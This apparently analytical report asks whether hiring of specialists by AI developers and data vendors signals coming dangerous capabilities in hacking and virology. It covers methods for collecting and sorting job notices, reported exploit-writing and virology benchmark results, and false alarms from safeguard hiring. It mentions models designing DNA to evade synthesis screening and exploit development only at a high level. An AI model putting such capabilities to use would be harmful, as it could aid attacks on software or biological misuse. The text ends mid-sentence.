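Developers' own careers pages avoid the problem of reposts. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for Epoch AI. They collected the data in early March 2026, grouped the roles by type of work, and compared Anthropic and OpenAI with a year earlier. Sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

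The adverts revealed a good deal about new products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build imaging systems for something portable and battery-powered and another for a researcher to run models on the device itself. From these and a mention of custom chips, Denain and Hutcheson inferred a portable gadget with a camera and its own AI chip. This kind of inference works because a company has to describe a product fairly closely to attract people who can build it. Mercor, however, can recruit people who know about viruses to grade a model's answers without describing the model at all.

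Denain and Hutcheson also looked at how the companies get their training data. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds RL environments and deals with the vendors that supply them. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods based on simulators and on models practising against themselves. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label data, which suggests that it prefers to keep this work in-house. The other three developers had no openings dedicated to human labelling. Denain and Hutcheson note that these developers also use human labellers at scale, but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly. Developers sometimes advertise for weapons specialists themselves, but anyone reading only their careers pages would miss most expert contractors at three of the four companies.

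Two of the study's caveats apply even more strongly to vendors. A notice shows that a company wants to fill a role, so a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. One notice may also lead to one hire, ten or none. Denain and Hutcheson found notices most informative when they revealed a new venture, because it can be hard to tell whether a role on an existing product is for expanding an old feature or building a new one. By that reasoning, a vendor's first notice for a kind of specialist it had never sought before would deserve more attention than its twentieth notice for biologists.

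### What is visible in China

Large Chinese developers recruit experts through their own platforms. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported on two of them, ByteDance's Xpert and Alibaba's Siriser. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on that report, describes teachers, engineers, architects and writers earning 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) for a task that can take hours. They show a model how they would write a proposal, assess whether a company is profitable or draft legal advice, and the platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work. The Chinese government supports this work, and on 3 June 2026 its National Data Administration called for industry experts to be more deeply involved in preparing training data, including data for reinforcement learning.

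Tencent opened a platform in November 2026. TMTPost's *大厂集体开启AI兼职众包时代*, published on 2 December, describes lawyers posting screenshots of a 100-yuan signing bonus on the social network Xiaohongshu, along with referral codes that earn them 20 yuan per recruit. These posts by the experts themselves are also public evidence of recruitment. The Chinese platforms pay between 200 and 5,000 yuan per question. Applicants in science and engineering need at least a master's degree, while lawyers, doctors and accountants need professional qualifications.

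An outsider can thus see pay rates, entry requirements and broad fields, but not the tasks. A virologist, for example, would presumably sign up under science and engineering, alongside physicists and chemists. Like Mercor, the platforms keep a reserve of experts, sorted by field, and record how well each one has worked. A developer moving its model into a new subject can therefore find suitable people at once, without a new advert. Some contracts also forbid experts to publish their work elsewhere, including on social media.

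Ordinary job openings in China reveal more. Huxiu's *字节凶猛* (2026) calls recruitment one of the most honest signals a company gives off. For the article, Claude read ByteDance's careers site on 5 October and collected all 11,187 openings for experienced staff in a few minutes, without logging in. A search for "AI" matched 4,791 of them, and 24% of those, or about 1,150, involved data or evaluation. ByteDance was recruiting staff by subject to grade a model's work in areas such as finance and medicine.

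ByteDance advertised for an *Expert Community Analyst* in Singapore to build a pool of overseas freelancers, chiefly programmers and industry experts, and to set their pay, tests and working procedures. The vacancy has since closed, but a copy of the notice survives on the website of one of ByteDance's investors. The notice shows that ByteDance wanted many foreign specialists, but not which industries they were to come from.

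In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) extended Epoch AI's method to six Chinese developers. Job descriptions that named particular software showed that ByteDance still ran its models on Nvidia chips, and others showed that it was exploring Chinese ones. The postings could not show how far it had moved from one to the other, because that would take figures on computing power, which no advert contains. They also found roles in AI for science at Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at DeepSeek or Moonshot. That category is far too broad to identify work on pathogens.

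Accounts differ on whether the Chinese platforms are becoming more important. TMTPost describes large developers bringing expert work in-house to improve quality, after years of outsourcing labelling. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) describes ByteDance moving from its own data to large purchases from outside suppliers. Both could be true if developers recruit experts directly for some tasks and buy finished datasets for others. Their own platforms would then show only part of the hiring.

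EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. An American vendor advertising for a biologist on behalf of an unnamed client may therefore be recruiting for a Chinese developer.

### How a monitor would collect and sort the notices

Collecting the notices is the easy part, and researchers were doing it on a large scale before language models could help. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022) studied Chinese demand for AI workers to inform American policymakers, using a dataset of 6.8 million postings, according to CSET's summary. A monitor of data vendors would need far fewer. Leaving aside for now whether the law allows it, the monitor would copy each vendor's listings every day, since a project may last less than a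 week. It would save the full text with the date of the copy, because a label like "Posted 2 months ago" doesn't give the posting date without it. Job sites would be a secondary source, mainly for notices that vendors have since withdrawn.

The next job is to remove duplicates. Titles are no help, so the monitor has to compare texts. A common method breaks each notice into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and divides the number of runs that two notices share by the number of different runs in both together:

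similarity = shared runs ÷ all different runs

Suppose each notice has 200 runs and they share 150. Together they have 200 + 200 − 150 = 250 different runs, so the similarity is 150 ÷ 250, or 0.6. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

The monitor should first delete any text that a vendor repeats in every notice. Mercor's list of investors and its instructions to applicants make up roughly 40% of the words in the $105 biologist notice. Two notices of equal length that shared only this text would still have a similarity score of about 0.25. After deleting it, the monitor counts the six copies of that notice as one and keeps the different jobs titled "Molecular Biologist" separate.

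The monitor must use judgement when two notices are nearly identical. Mercor advertised a *Biology Expert* job on the Royal Society of Biology's job board, paying biologists $30 to $75 an hour to write original questions and rate their difficulty. In August 2026 its *Biology PhD* notice appeared there with almost the same duties at $60 to $75. Mercor may have raised the minimum pay on an old project or started a new one. The monitor can't tell which from the notices, so it should record them as related and avoid counting them as either one project or two. The monitor also needs a rule for notices that list several cities. Wu and colleagues divided each notice equally among its cities, so a job open in four cities added a quarter to each city's count.

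Someone then has to decide what each notice is about. *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (Magrini, 2025) describes how the labour-market data company Lightcast does this. It keeps a list of more than 350 AI skills and counts a posting as an AI job if it mentions at least one. Magrini warns that adverts contain only what employers choose to include, and that some employers retrain their own staff without advertising.

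A similar rule for virology would work badly. It would pick up the $105 biologist notice, which accepts virology as one of several degrees and which Monster tagged with virology as a skill. A stricter rule could count only notices that require a virologist. Of the notices above, that would keep the ones from ActiveFence and from London, where the work includes testing models, and drop both of Mercor's. A better approach would record separately whether a speciality is required, preferred or acceptable, what the contractor will do, and what purpose the employer states. Unusual conditions, such as the one about US persons, should have their own entry.

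Monitors classifying job notices by purpose need an "unclear" category, because the way they handle missing information can greatly change the result. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones, but this counted some postings with no stated requirement as asking for zero years. When they used only postings that gave a number, the Chinese average rose to 3.4. Similarly, counting every notice of unknown purpose as capability training would exaggerate the danger, while counting them all as safeguard work would hide it.

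Language models can do most of this reading, with people checking a sample. The monitor would then calculate what share of the vendor's notices are sensitive. If Mercor went from five virology notices among 500 to ten among 1,000, the share would still be 1%. Even a change in that share would be hard to interpret while standing pools make it unclear when projects begin. If a vendor shared the start dates of some finished projects, the monitor could check whether the vendor's public notices had changed before the work began.

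## Whether expert hiring comes before dangerous capabilities

A rise in job notices for exploit writers or virologists gives early warning only if a developer needs those people before its model can learn the skill. There is good evidence that tasks written by specialists improve a model at office work. But some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in 2026 came in models that Anthropic says it did not train for hacking. In virology, models already outscore experts on a demanding test, and they may have learned much of what they know from published text that no vendor had to commission.

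### What specialists' tasks did for office work

The clearest public evidence that training on expert data works is Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). Mercor used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slide shows, as well as email and chat.

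Mercor then tested the model on the 480 tasks of its APEX-Agents benchmark. These have the same format as the training tasks but share no prompts or simulated companies with them, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It solved 16.11% of them on the first attempt before training and 27.29% afterwards. A smaller Qwen model improved by about as much. Two earlier runs used other open models. Mercor (2026) reported in January that training on 874 tasks nearly doubled one model's score, and Mercor (2026) reported in February that training on about 2,000 tasks took another to the top of the benchmark's corporate law ranking.

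A small amount of expert work can therefore have a large effect. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 1,928 tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million.

Mercor sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result. It also chose its training settings by comparing scores on the same 480 tasks it used for the final test, which probably inflates the final score a little. It did not try tasks written by an AI model, so the experiment cannot show that the specialists were necessary. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to experts. Mercor raised the smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training by fixing faults in the software around the model.

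Mercor also did not test a dangerous skill, and two of its other results are reasons to be cautious about assuming that virology would work the same way. On GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of advanced academic knowledge, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error. The training seems to have taught the models to carry out long assignments without adding to their knowledge of science. But both models improved on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, even though the training tasks came from consultants, bankers and lawyers. Someone watching Mercor recruit those professions would have had no reason to expect better command-line skills.

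The 1,928 tasks were also an "off-the-shelf" set from Mercor. The first customer may buy such a set long after the specialists have finished it, and later customers can use it to train the same skill without causing any new hiring.

The time it takes to write new tasks gives a rough idea of how much warning a watcher could get once a developer orders them. An expert who helped teach OpenAI's o3 told Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, that he could come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model failed. At that pace, 50 specialists would need 10 to 13 weeks to write 1,928 tasks, and 500 would need about a week. Tasks that require simulating whole companies probably take longer. A vendor can shorten the lead time by hiring more people, but that also makes the hiring easier to notice.

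### Hacking skill in 2026

Cyberattack is the best field for checking whether hiring comes first, because models improved at it several times in 2026 and outsiders measured some of the improvements.

| 2026 | Results from models | Datable notices from Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber risk | |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview writes 181 Firefox exploits; an earlier model wrote 2 | |
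| 15 June | | Information security analyst, on Canada's Job Bank |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 writes 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench; Opus 4.8 wrote 2 | |
| About August | | Offensive security researchers, $200–250 an hour |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | |
| 1 December | Two Astra models break into the UK's hardest test network | |

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports the April result. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous skills, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete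 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

In September, the security company Irregular published its own comparison of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easier real-world challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

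The December test used a network called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish before an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

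Mercor's notices look late, since both appeared after the jump in April. Mercor may have taken earlier ones down, so the gap in the table does not prove that nobody was hiring. The August notice appeared only a few weeks before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had already been delaying parts of Astra's development for several weeks because an earlier assessment had suggested that the model might reach Critical. The specialists who answered the notice are therefore very unlikely to have given Astra that level of skill.

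They could in principle have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mercor did not name its client. The timing isn't good evidence of a link either, because results came so often. Of the 299 days from 5 February to 30 November, 94% were followed by another of the table's results within 90 days, so a notice posted on a random day would probably have been followed by one too.

### Skills the developer did not order

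Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the company did not explicitly train the model to have them.

Anthropic has since tried to hold the skill back. While training Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to ITPro. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from the next two models in that line, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 still improved substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports results on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In 410 attempts, Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 wrote two. On the Firefox test, the share of attempts that produced a working exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%.

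General improvement can do this because finding a security hole is much like ordinary debugging. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it found something or gave up. A programmer tracing the cause of a crash does nearly the same thing, so training a model on thousands of ordinary repair tasks also trains it in much of what an attacker does.

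Someone monitoring job notices for exploit writers would have missed this. The relevant specialists, if there were any, were software engineers, and vendors advertise for them all the time. Monitoring those notices too would not help, because almost every developer is trying to improve its models' coding, and nobody could tell from the notices whether the result would be a new hacking skill or an ordinary improvement in programming.

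The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) raises the suspicion that the April jump was not a by-product, and that Anthropic had explicitly and seriously used reinforcement learning to produce it. Anthropic has a reason to prefer the by-product account, because a company looks less responsible for a dangerous skill it did not set out to create. Its wording is also compatible with some relevant training, since a developer could truthfully say that it did not deliberately train a model on cybersecurity tasks even if many of its coding tasks involved the kinds of memory error that attackers exploit.

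Still, the British institute's view is close to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company, and that the institute increasingly sees such skills as a product of general progress in autonomy and programming. This explanation also fits the Opus results better than secret training does. If Anthropic had secretly trained Opus 5 to hack, it would have taken a considerable risk with a formal safety document to gain a skill it was telling customers it would block.

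OpenAI provides the main counterexample. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If outside specialists wrote the training tasks, an observer with good records might have seen the hiring in late 2025. OpenAI does not say who wrote them, and its own security researchers could have done so. The measured gain was also fairly modest. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on a set of hacking-competition puzzles, ten points more than its predecessor. OpenAI's September announcement about Astra explains at length how the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but not how the model learned to write exploits.

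Sometimes the hiring comes after the capability. After Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check them before it told the software's maintainers. The contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anyone who noticed that recruitment would have learned about a capability that Anthropic already had. Mercor's August notice sought people to check AI-written analyses of vulnerabilities. It fits this pattern at least as well as it fits hiring to train a model, because a model must already be fairly good at hacking before its attempts are worth paying an expert $250 an hour to check.

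### What models know about viruses

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also shows how much models have improved in biology. One of its tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

| | Score on the virology test |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 0.22 |
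| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 |

The Opus 5 score is the best from several versions of the model saved during training, including one without safeguards, because Anthropic wanted to estimate the model's maximum capability. Opus 5 also scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two longer tests of planning how to obtain and build a virus. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 on these tests notable. In a test of designing DNA to evade screening by companies that make it to order, the model produced usable designs for seven of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that differences between models on this test would carry over to real attempts.

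A model can also score well on test questions without being able to finish a project. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of the shorter biology tests, but an early version of it did worse on a longer task. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. The early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

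It is unclear how much of this the models learned from virologists. Anthropic says only that it trained Opus 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. The private datasets might include tasks from expert contractors. But the scientific literature on viruses is very large, and a model trained on most of it learns a great deal of virology even if no one recruits a virologist. Anthropic engages people through data work platforms, and the tasks it mentions are choosing between answers and two kinds of safeguard work, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

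Researchers can investigate where a model's knowledge comes from by removing some of its training text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subjects but no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the dangerous material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

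So the data seem to matter a great deal in biology, unlike in hacking. A small model's general knowledge did not make up for the missing virology, though a much larger model's might fill in more of the gaps. This is encouraging for anyone tracking the inputs to a dangerous skill, but less so for anyone watching job notices, because the input that mattered was bulk text. A developer that leaves virology papers in its training data gets most of the knowledge from them, and one that has filtered them out could put them back without consulting a virologist.

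If specialists do make a difference in biology, they are more likely to improve a model's ability to finish a long project. Opus 5 failed at this, and Mercor's office tasks improved this kind of ability while scores on science exams stayed flat. A notice seeking virologists to reconstruct an entire laboratory workflow, including failed attempts and troubleshooting, would therefore be more worrying than one seeking virologists to write difficult questions.

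Vendors would also need better experts than before. Palazzolo's linguist found GPT-5 harder to stump than o3, and a virologist who scores 0.22 on a test will struggle to write questions that a model scoring 0.59 gets wrong. Vendors may increasingly need to recruit from the few hundred people at the top of the field, which would be easier to notice.

### Doing without the specialists

A developer may be able to skip the specialists by having a model write the tasks. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent builds practice environments for business work, including a way to check the answers. Training on these environments improved models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters. On a customer service test, scores rose from 48.8 to 58.7 for airline tasks and from 70.4 to 73.6 for retail tasks. The gains extended to mathematics, coding and scientific computing.

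Mercor's result and this one come from different tests, so they cannot show whether specialists or models write better tasks. It would be easy enough to find out by training one copy of a model on 2,000 tasks written by specialists and another copy on 2,000 written by models, then testing both on a third set. Even then, a result for business tasks might not hold for virology. A model can invent a plausible company and its accounts, and a program can check the sums, but somebody still has to know whether an invented laboratory procedure would work.

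Hacking is much easier to check automatically. ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and several partners including Anthropic and OpenAI, turns 869 real vulnerabilities into tasks. Most of the vulnerabilities come from public bug reports and similar records. The model gets the faulty program and an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds if it can read a secret code stored where it has no permission to look. The code changes each time so the model can't guess it, and a second AI agent checks that the attack used the right flaw. Anthropic uses ExploitGym for testing, but a developer could build practice tasks the same way. The developer would need software engineers to set up the programs, but the security expertise is already in the bug reports, which people wrote years ago for other reasons.

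This weakens the signal even when a developer trains the dangerous skill on purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example, since a model can learn to identify vulnerabilities by practising on ones that people have already found and fixed.

Some biological skills can also be checked automatically. For one of Anthropic's tests, Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model had to predict which would assemble properly, and Dyno compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. A developer with enough such measurements could reward a model for correct predictions without asking a virologist to write a rubric. Watching who obtains the data would then make more sense than watching who hires experts, which is the idea behind proposals to restrict the riskiest biological datasets.

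Experts are hardest to replace when the work takes a long time, the knowledge it requires is not written down, and no program or measurement can show whether the answer is right. Practical laboratory work with pathogens has all three features, while writing exploits for known flaws has almost none, so expert recruitment would probably be a better warning sign of biological weapons capabilities than of cyberattack capabilities.

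### Testing the signal on past models

Researchers could find out how often notices have come before new capabilities by going through old ones in public web archives and on job sites. The main danger is hindsight. Someone who already knows that a model improved in April can always find a burst of notices in January, or choose a definition of "burst" that produces one. The researchers should therefore publish their rules before they open the archive. The numbers here are only examples:

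| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Alarm | At least three different notices in 30 days that require the speciality |
| Capability event | A model is the first to reach a chosen score on a chosen test |
| Hit | An event with an alarm 30 to 180 days before it |
| Miss | An event with no alarm in that period |
| Lead time | Days from the alarm to the first version of the model that reached the score |

Continuous hiring should count as one alarm, and a new alarm should be counted only after a month without hiring. The people who classify the notices should not know when the models improved. If the archive has no copies of a vendor's pages for the months before an event, the researchers should record that event as unobserved rather than as a miss, because the vendor may have posted notices that the archive did not save.

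The best date for a capability is when an unfinished version of the model first passed the test, because a model has a skill before anyone announces it, sometimes long before. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, and the British institute published its test of the model on 1 December. Using the later date would add three months of lead time that nobody could have used. Anthropic tests several versions of each model during training, so developers may have the earlier dates, and embedded evaluators could ask for them. Otherwise, researchers would have to use announcement dates and treat every lead time as an upper limit.

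They would then compare the hits with chance by moving the alarms to random dates a few thousand times and counting the hits each time. If results arrived as often as they did in 2026, random alarms would get many hits. The signal should also beat a simple forecast that existing trends will continue. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February estimate by the British institute of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 56% every three months. Extending this trend requires no job notices, so the notices would have to add information, such as which developer will improve or when progress will run ahead of the trend, as it did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

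After the scoring, the researchers should ask developers how each skill arose, then sort the skills that monitoring missed by their origin. If a developer used outside specialists to train a missed skill directly, better monitoring might catch the next case. If the skill came from general training, there was no specialist hiring to find. Some developers will refuse to answer, and those cases need their own category.

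Five or six events would show little about how reliable the signal is. If the signal catches half of all events, it would catch between one and four out of five about 94% of the time, so the researchers could easily mistake it for a very good signal or a nearly useless one. To gather enough events, they would need to include several fields and several years.

Law would be a good field in which to first test whether expert hiring comes before capability gains. Vendors recruit lawyers openly, benchmarks such as APEX-Agents measure how well models do legal work, and developers have little reason to hide that they want to improve it. If job notices for lawyers don't reliably come before improvements in legal work, those for virologists are unlikely to be a more reliable early sign of gains in virology.

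## False alarms and what they cost

In March 2026, users of the social network X shared an Anthropic job advert for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives. Some assumed it was a joke. Mashable's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert. Here's why* (2026) reports that it reminded others of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally creates a hostile AI.

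Anthropic wanted the specialist to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), the full advert, offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year to someone with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence and knowledge of dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. The duties included testing Claude on these subjects, helping engineers build systems that detect dangerous requests, and checking users' conversations for violations. A spokesperson told Mashable that the job was on the Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse.

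OpenAI was also hiring, offering up to $455,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

This hiring began before March. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, wrote on 21 January about Anthropic's advert and a more senior OpenAI job paying at least $460,000. At the end of April, Anthropic's advert appeared on another job board with the same pay. Both adverts were probably for one vacancy that stayed open for three months, and anyone who relied on the March news would have dated it two months late.

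News coverage could also obscure the job's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) gave the right purpose in its headline but then said the new employee would help "train its Claude AI". The duties Anthropic listed involve testing, detection and enforcement.

By July, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including one for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Anthropic told Axios that it regularly hires such experts to test its systems before release and names the exact harm in the job title to attract the right candidates.

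Press coverage stayed suspicious. In September, Anthropic advertised for someone to decide which uses of Claude involving conventional weapons to allow. *Worried About AI Ending Humanity, Anthropic Is Hiring Someone* (Dellinger, 2026) accused the company of hypocrisy. In October, Google DeepMind advertised for nuclear physicists to assess the risks of its models. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) explained this purpose, but also suggested that the advert might reveal a lot about the future big technology companies have in mind for humanity.

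An automated monitor has already flagged hiring of this kind. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents in which an AI system classifies news stories. The system filed the March adverts as an "AI hazard" in *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026), and the July openings as another in *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Both entries recorded that the hiring was meant to prevent harm, but the label fit the database's definition because the misuse the companies feared was plausible. The number of hazards can therefore rise when companies hire more people to work on safety, which makes it an unreliable measure of danger.

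### Does safeguard work spread the knowledge?

Some critics accept the companies' explanation but still object. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, asked in the BBC report whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. Hare added that no treaty covers this work and that it is "happening out of sight". These critics worry that safeguard work gives a model information about weapons, even if the developer then tells the model not to use it.

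The risk depends on where the material goes. The model learns nothing from test questions that are kept out of training. A developer can also train a separate filter to recognise a recipe for a nerve agent without showing the recipe to the main model. Training the main model to refuse dangerous questions exposes it to those questions, but not necessarily to the answers. The larger risk is probably that someone could steal a set of weapons questions with expert answers, or that the developer could later use it to reward the model for answering correctly.

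According to Wilkins, Google DeepMind wants the physicists to design tests that are "demonstrably unclassified" and outside export controls, using related scientific subjects as stand-ins for weapons topics. These stand-ins make the material safer, but they also make the work look more like teaching a model ordinary physics.

### Why protective and dangerous hiring look alike

A tester has to know how a weapon is made to find out whether a model can help someone make it. Anthropic's specialist will describe the ingredients, production routes and weaponisation techniques that an attacker might use. In its *Chemist* advert, Google DeepMind asks for someone to measure how well a model overcomes the main obstacles to obtaining the ingredients for a chemical weapon, making it and turning it into something usable. A developer that wanted to teach a model these skills would start with the same list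 of obstacles.

Building filters also requires knowledge of weapons. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a set of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine.

The wording of adverts can add to the confusion. In *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI advertises for engineers who can "push the boundaries of our frontier models". The person hired will work on the team that measures dangerous capabilities and keeps safeguards up to date, but the phrase sounds like a job making models more capable.

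Some companies hire experts to make models better at biology for good reasons. Anthropic wants to hire researchers for its life sciences group to develop "novel evaluation frameworks and training strategies", and has described the goal as making Claude a "superhuman life sciences research assistant". A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also be used to create a bioweapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

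A monitor has to decide what counts as a true alarm. If only deliberate weapons training counts, there may be almost none at the large American developers. A wider definition would count any training likely to produce a skill that would significantly help someone cause mass harm. A project to speed up vaccine research could then qualify, even if everyone working on it has good intentions. The wider definition is more useful for early warning because someone could misuse the skill whatever the developer intended.

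### Features that might tell them apart

A very large order is more likely to be for training than for testing. In Mercor's experiment with consultants, bankers and lawyers, the training set was about four times the size of the test set. But a filter may also need thousands of examples, and job notices rarely give the number of tasks or people.

The duration of the work is a less useful signal because developers keep ordering training tasks as their models improve and also have to replace old tests. OpenAI wants its biological and chemical risk researcher to keep existing evaluations up to date. Google DeepMind offered its chemist a 12-month contract, and offered a nuclear engineer two years to create safety evaluations.

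Automatic scoring doesn't distinguish training from testing, since reinforcement learning and large-scale testing both require a way to grade a very large number of attempts. OpenAI's risk researcher will define "datasets, graders, rubrics" for evaluations, and the person hired through its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* advert will help set the success criteria for misuse scenarios.

The difficulty of the tasks could help show whether a client is training a model or testing one. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly wanted training tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, whereas a test can be full of tasks that no model solves yet. If a client told a vendor to throw out most tasks that the model always fails, the client would probably be training a model. An outsider would have to see the client's instructions to the vendor to know this.

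The team that ordered the work is probably the best clue to its purpose. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advert for cybersecurity is for a job on the team that leads the company's reinforcement learning (RL). The engineer will build RL environments and put them into "production training runs", so this is clearly capability training. Anthropic says it wants to improve defensive skills, such as fixing vulnerabilities, but many of these skills also help an attacker.

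Even so, the team's name can mislead. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) advertised a very similar job in Zürich under its Security team, which the company describes as protecting its AI systems. In 2025, Anthropic listed reinforcement learning experiments among the activities of a team that works to prevent misuse. The person hired through OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* will both measure what models can do and build environments to train them. Data vendors usually name neither the team nor the client, although Mercor labeled one biology notice "AI Safety".

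A US-persons requirement and a weapon's name in a job title are also easy to misread. OpenAI restricts its risk researcher job to US persons because the work may involve technical data under export control. The same restriction on a vendor's notice suggests a sensitive subject, but readers can't tell from it whether the client wants to teach a model that subject or block it. A weapon's name in a job title may even be a sign of safeguard work. Anthropic names the harm on purpose, while a developer training a dangerous skill would have good reason not to. A monitor who searched for "chemical weapons" would mostly find people trying to prevent their use.

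### How many alarms would be true

Even a fairly good monitor would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous training were rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that vendors and developers run 200 recruitment drives for sensitive specialists in a year, and that 10 of them serve dangerous capability training. The monitor flags 80% of those 10 and 30% of the other 190. It gives 8 true alarms and 57 false ones, so its positive predictive value is:

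8 ÷ (8 + 57) ≈ 12%

About seven in eight alarms would be false, even though the monitor caught most of the dangerous projects.

Investigators could also require a second sign, such as a credible account from an employee. If that sign turns up in 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, an average of 5.6 true alarms and 5.7 false ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises to about 50%. But the monitor then misses an average of 4.4 of the 10 dangerous projects, up from 2.

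These results depend heavily on the base rate:

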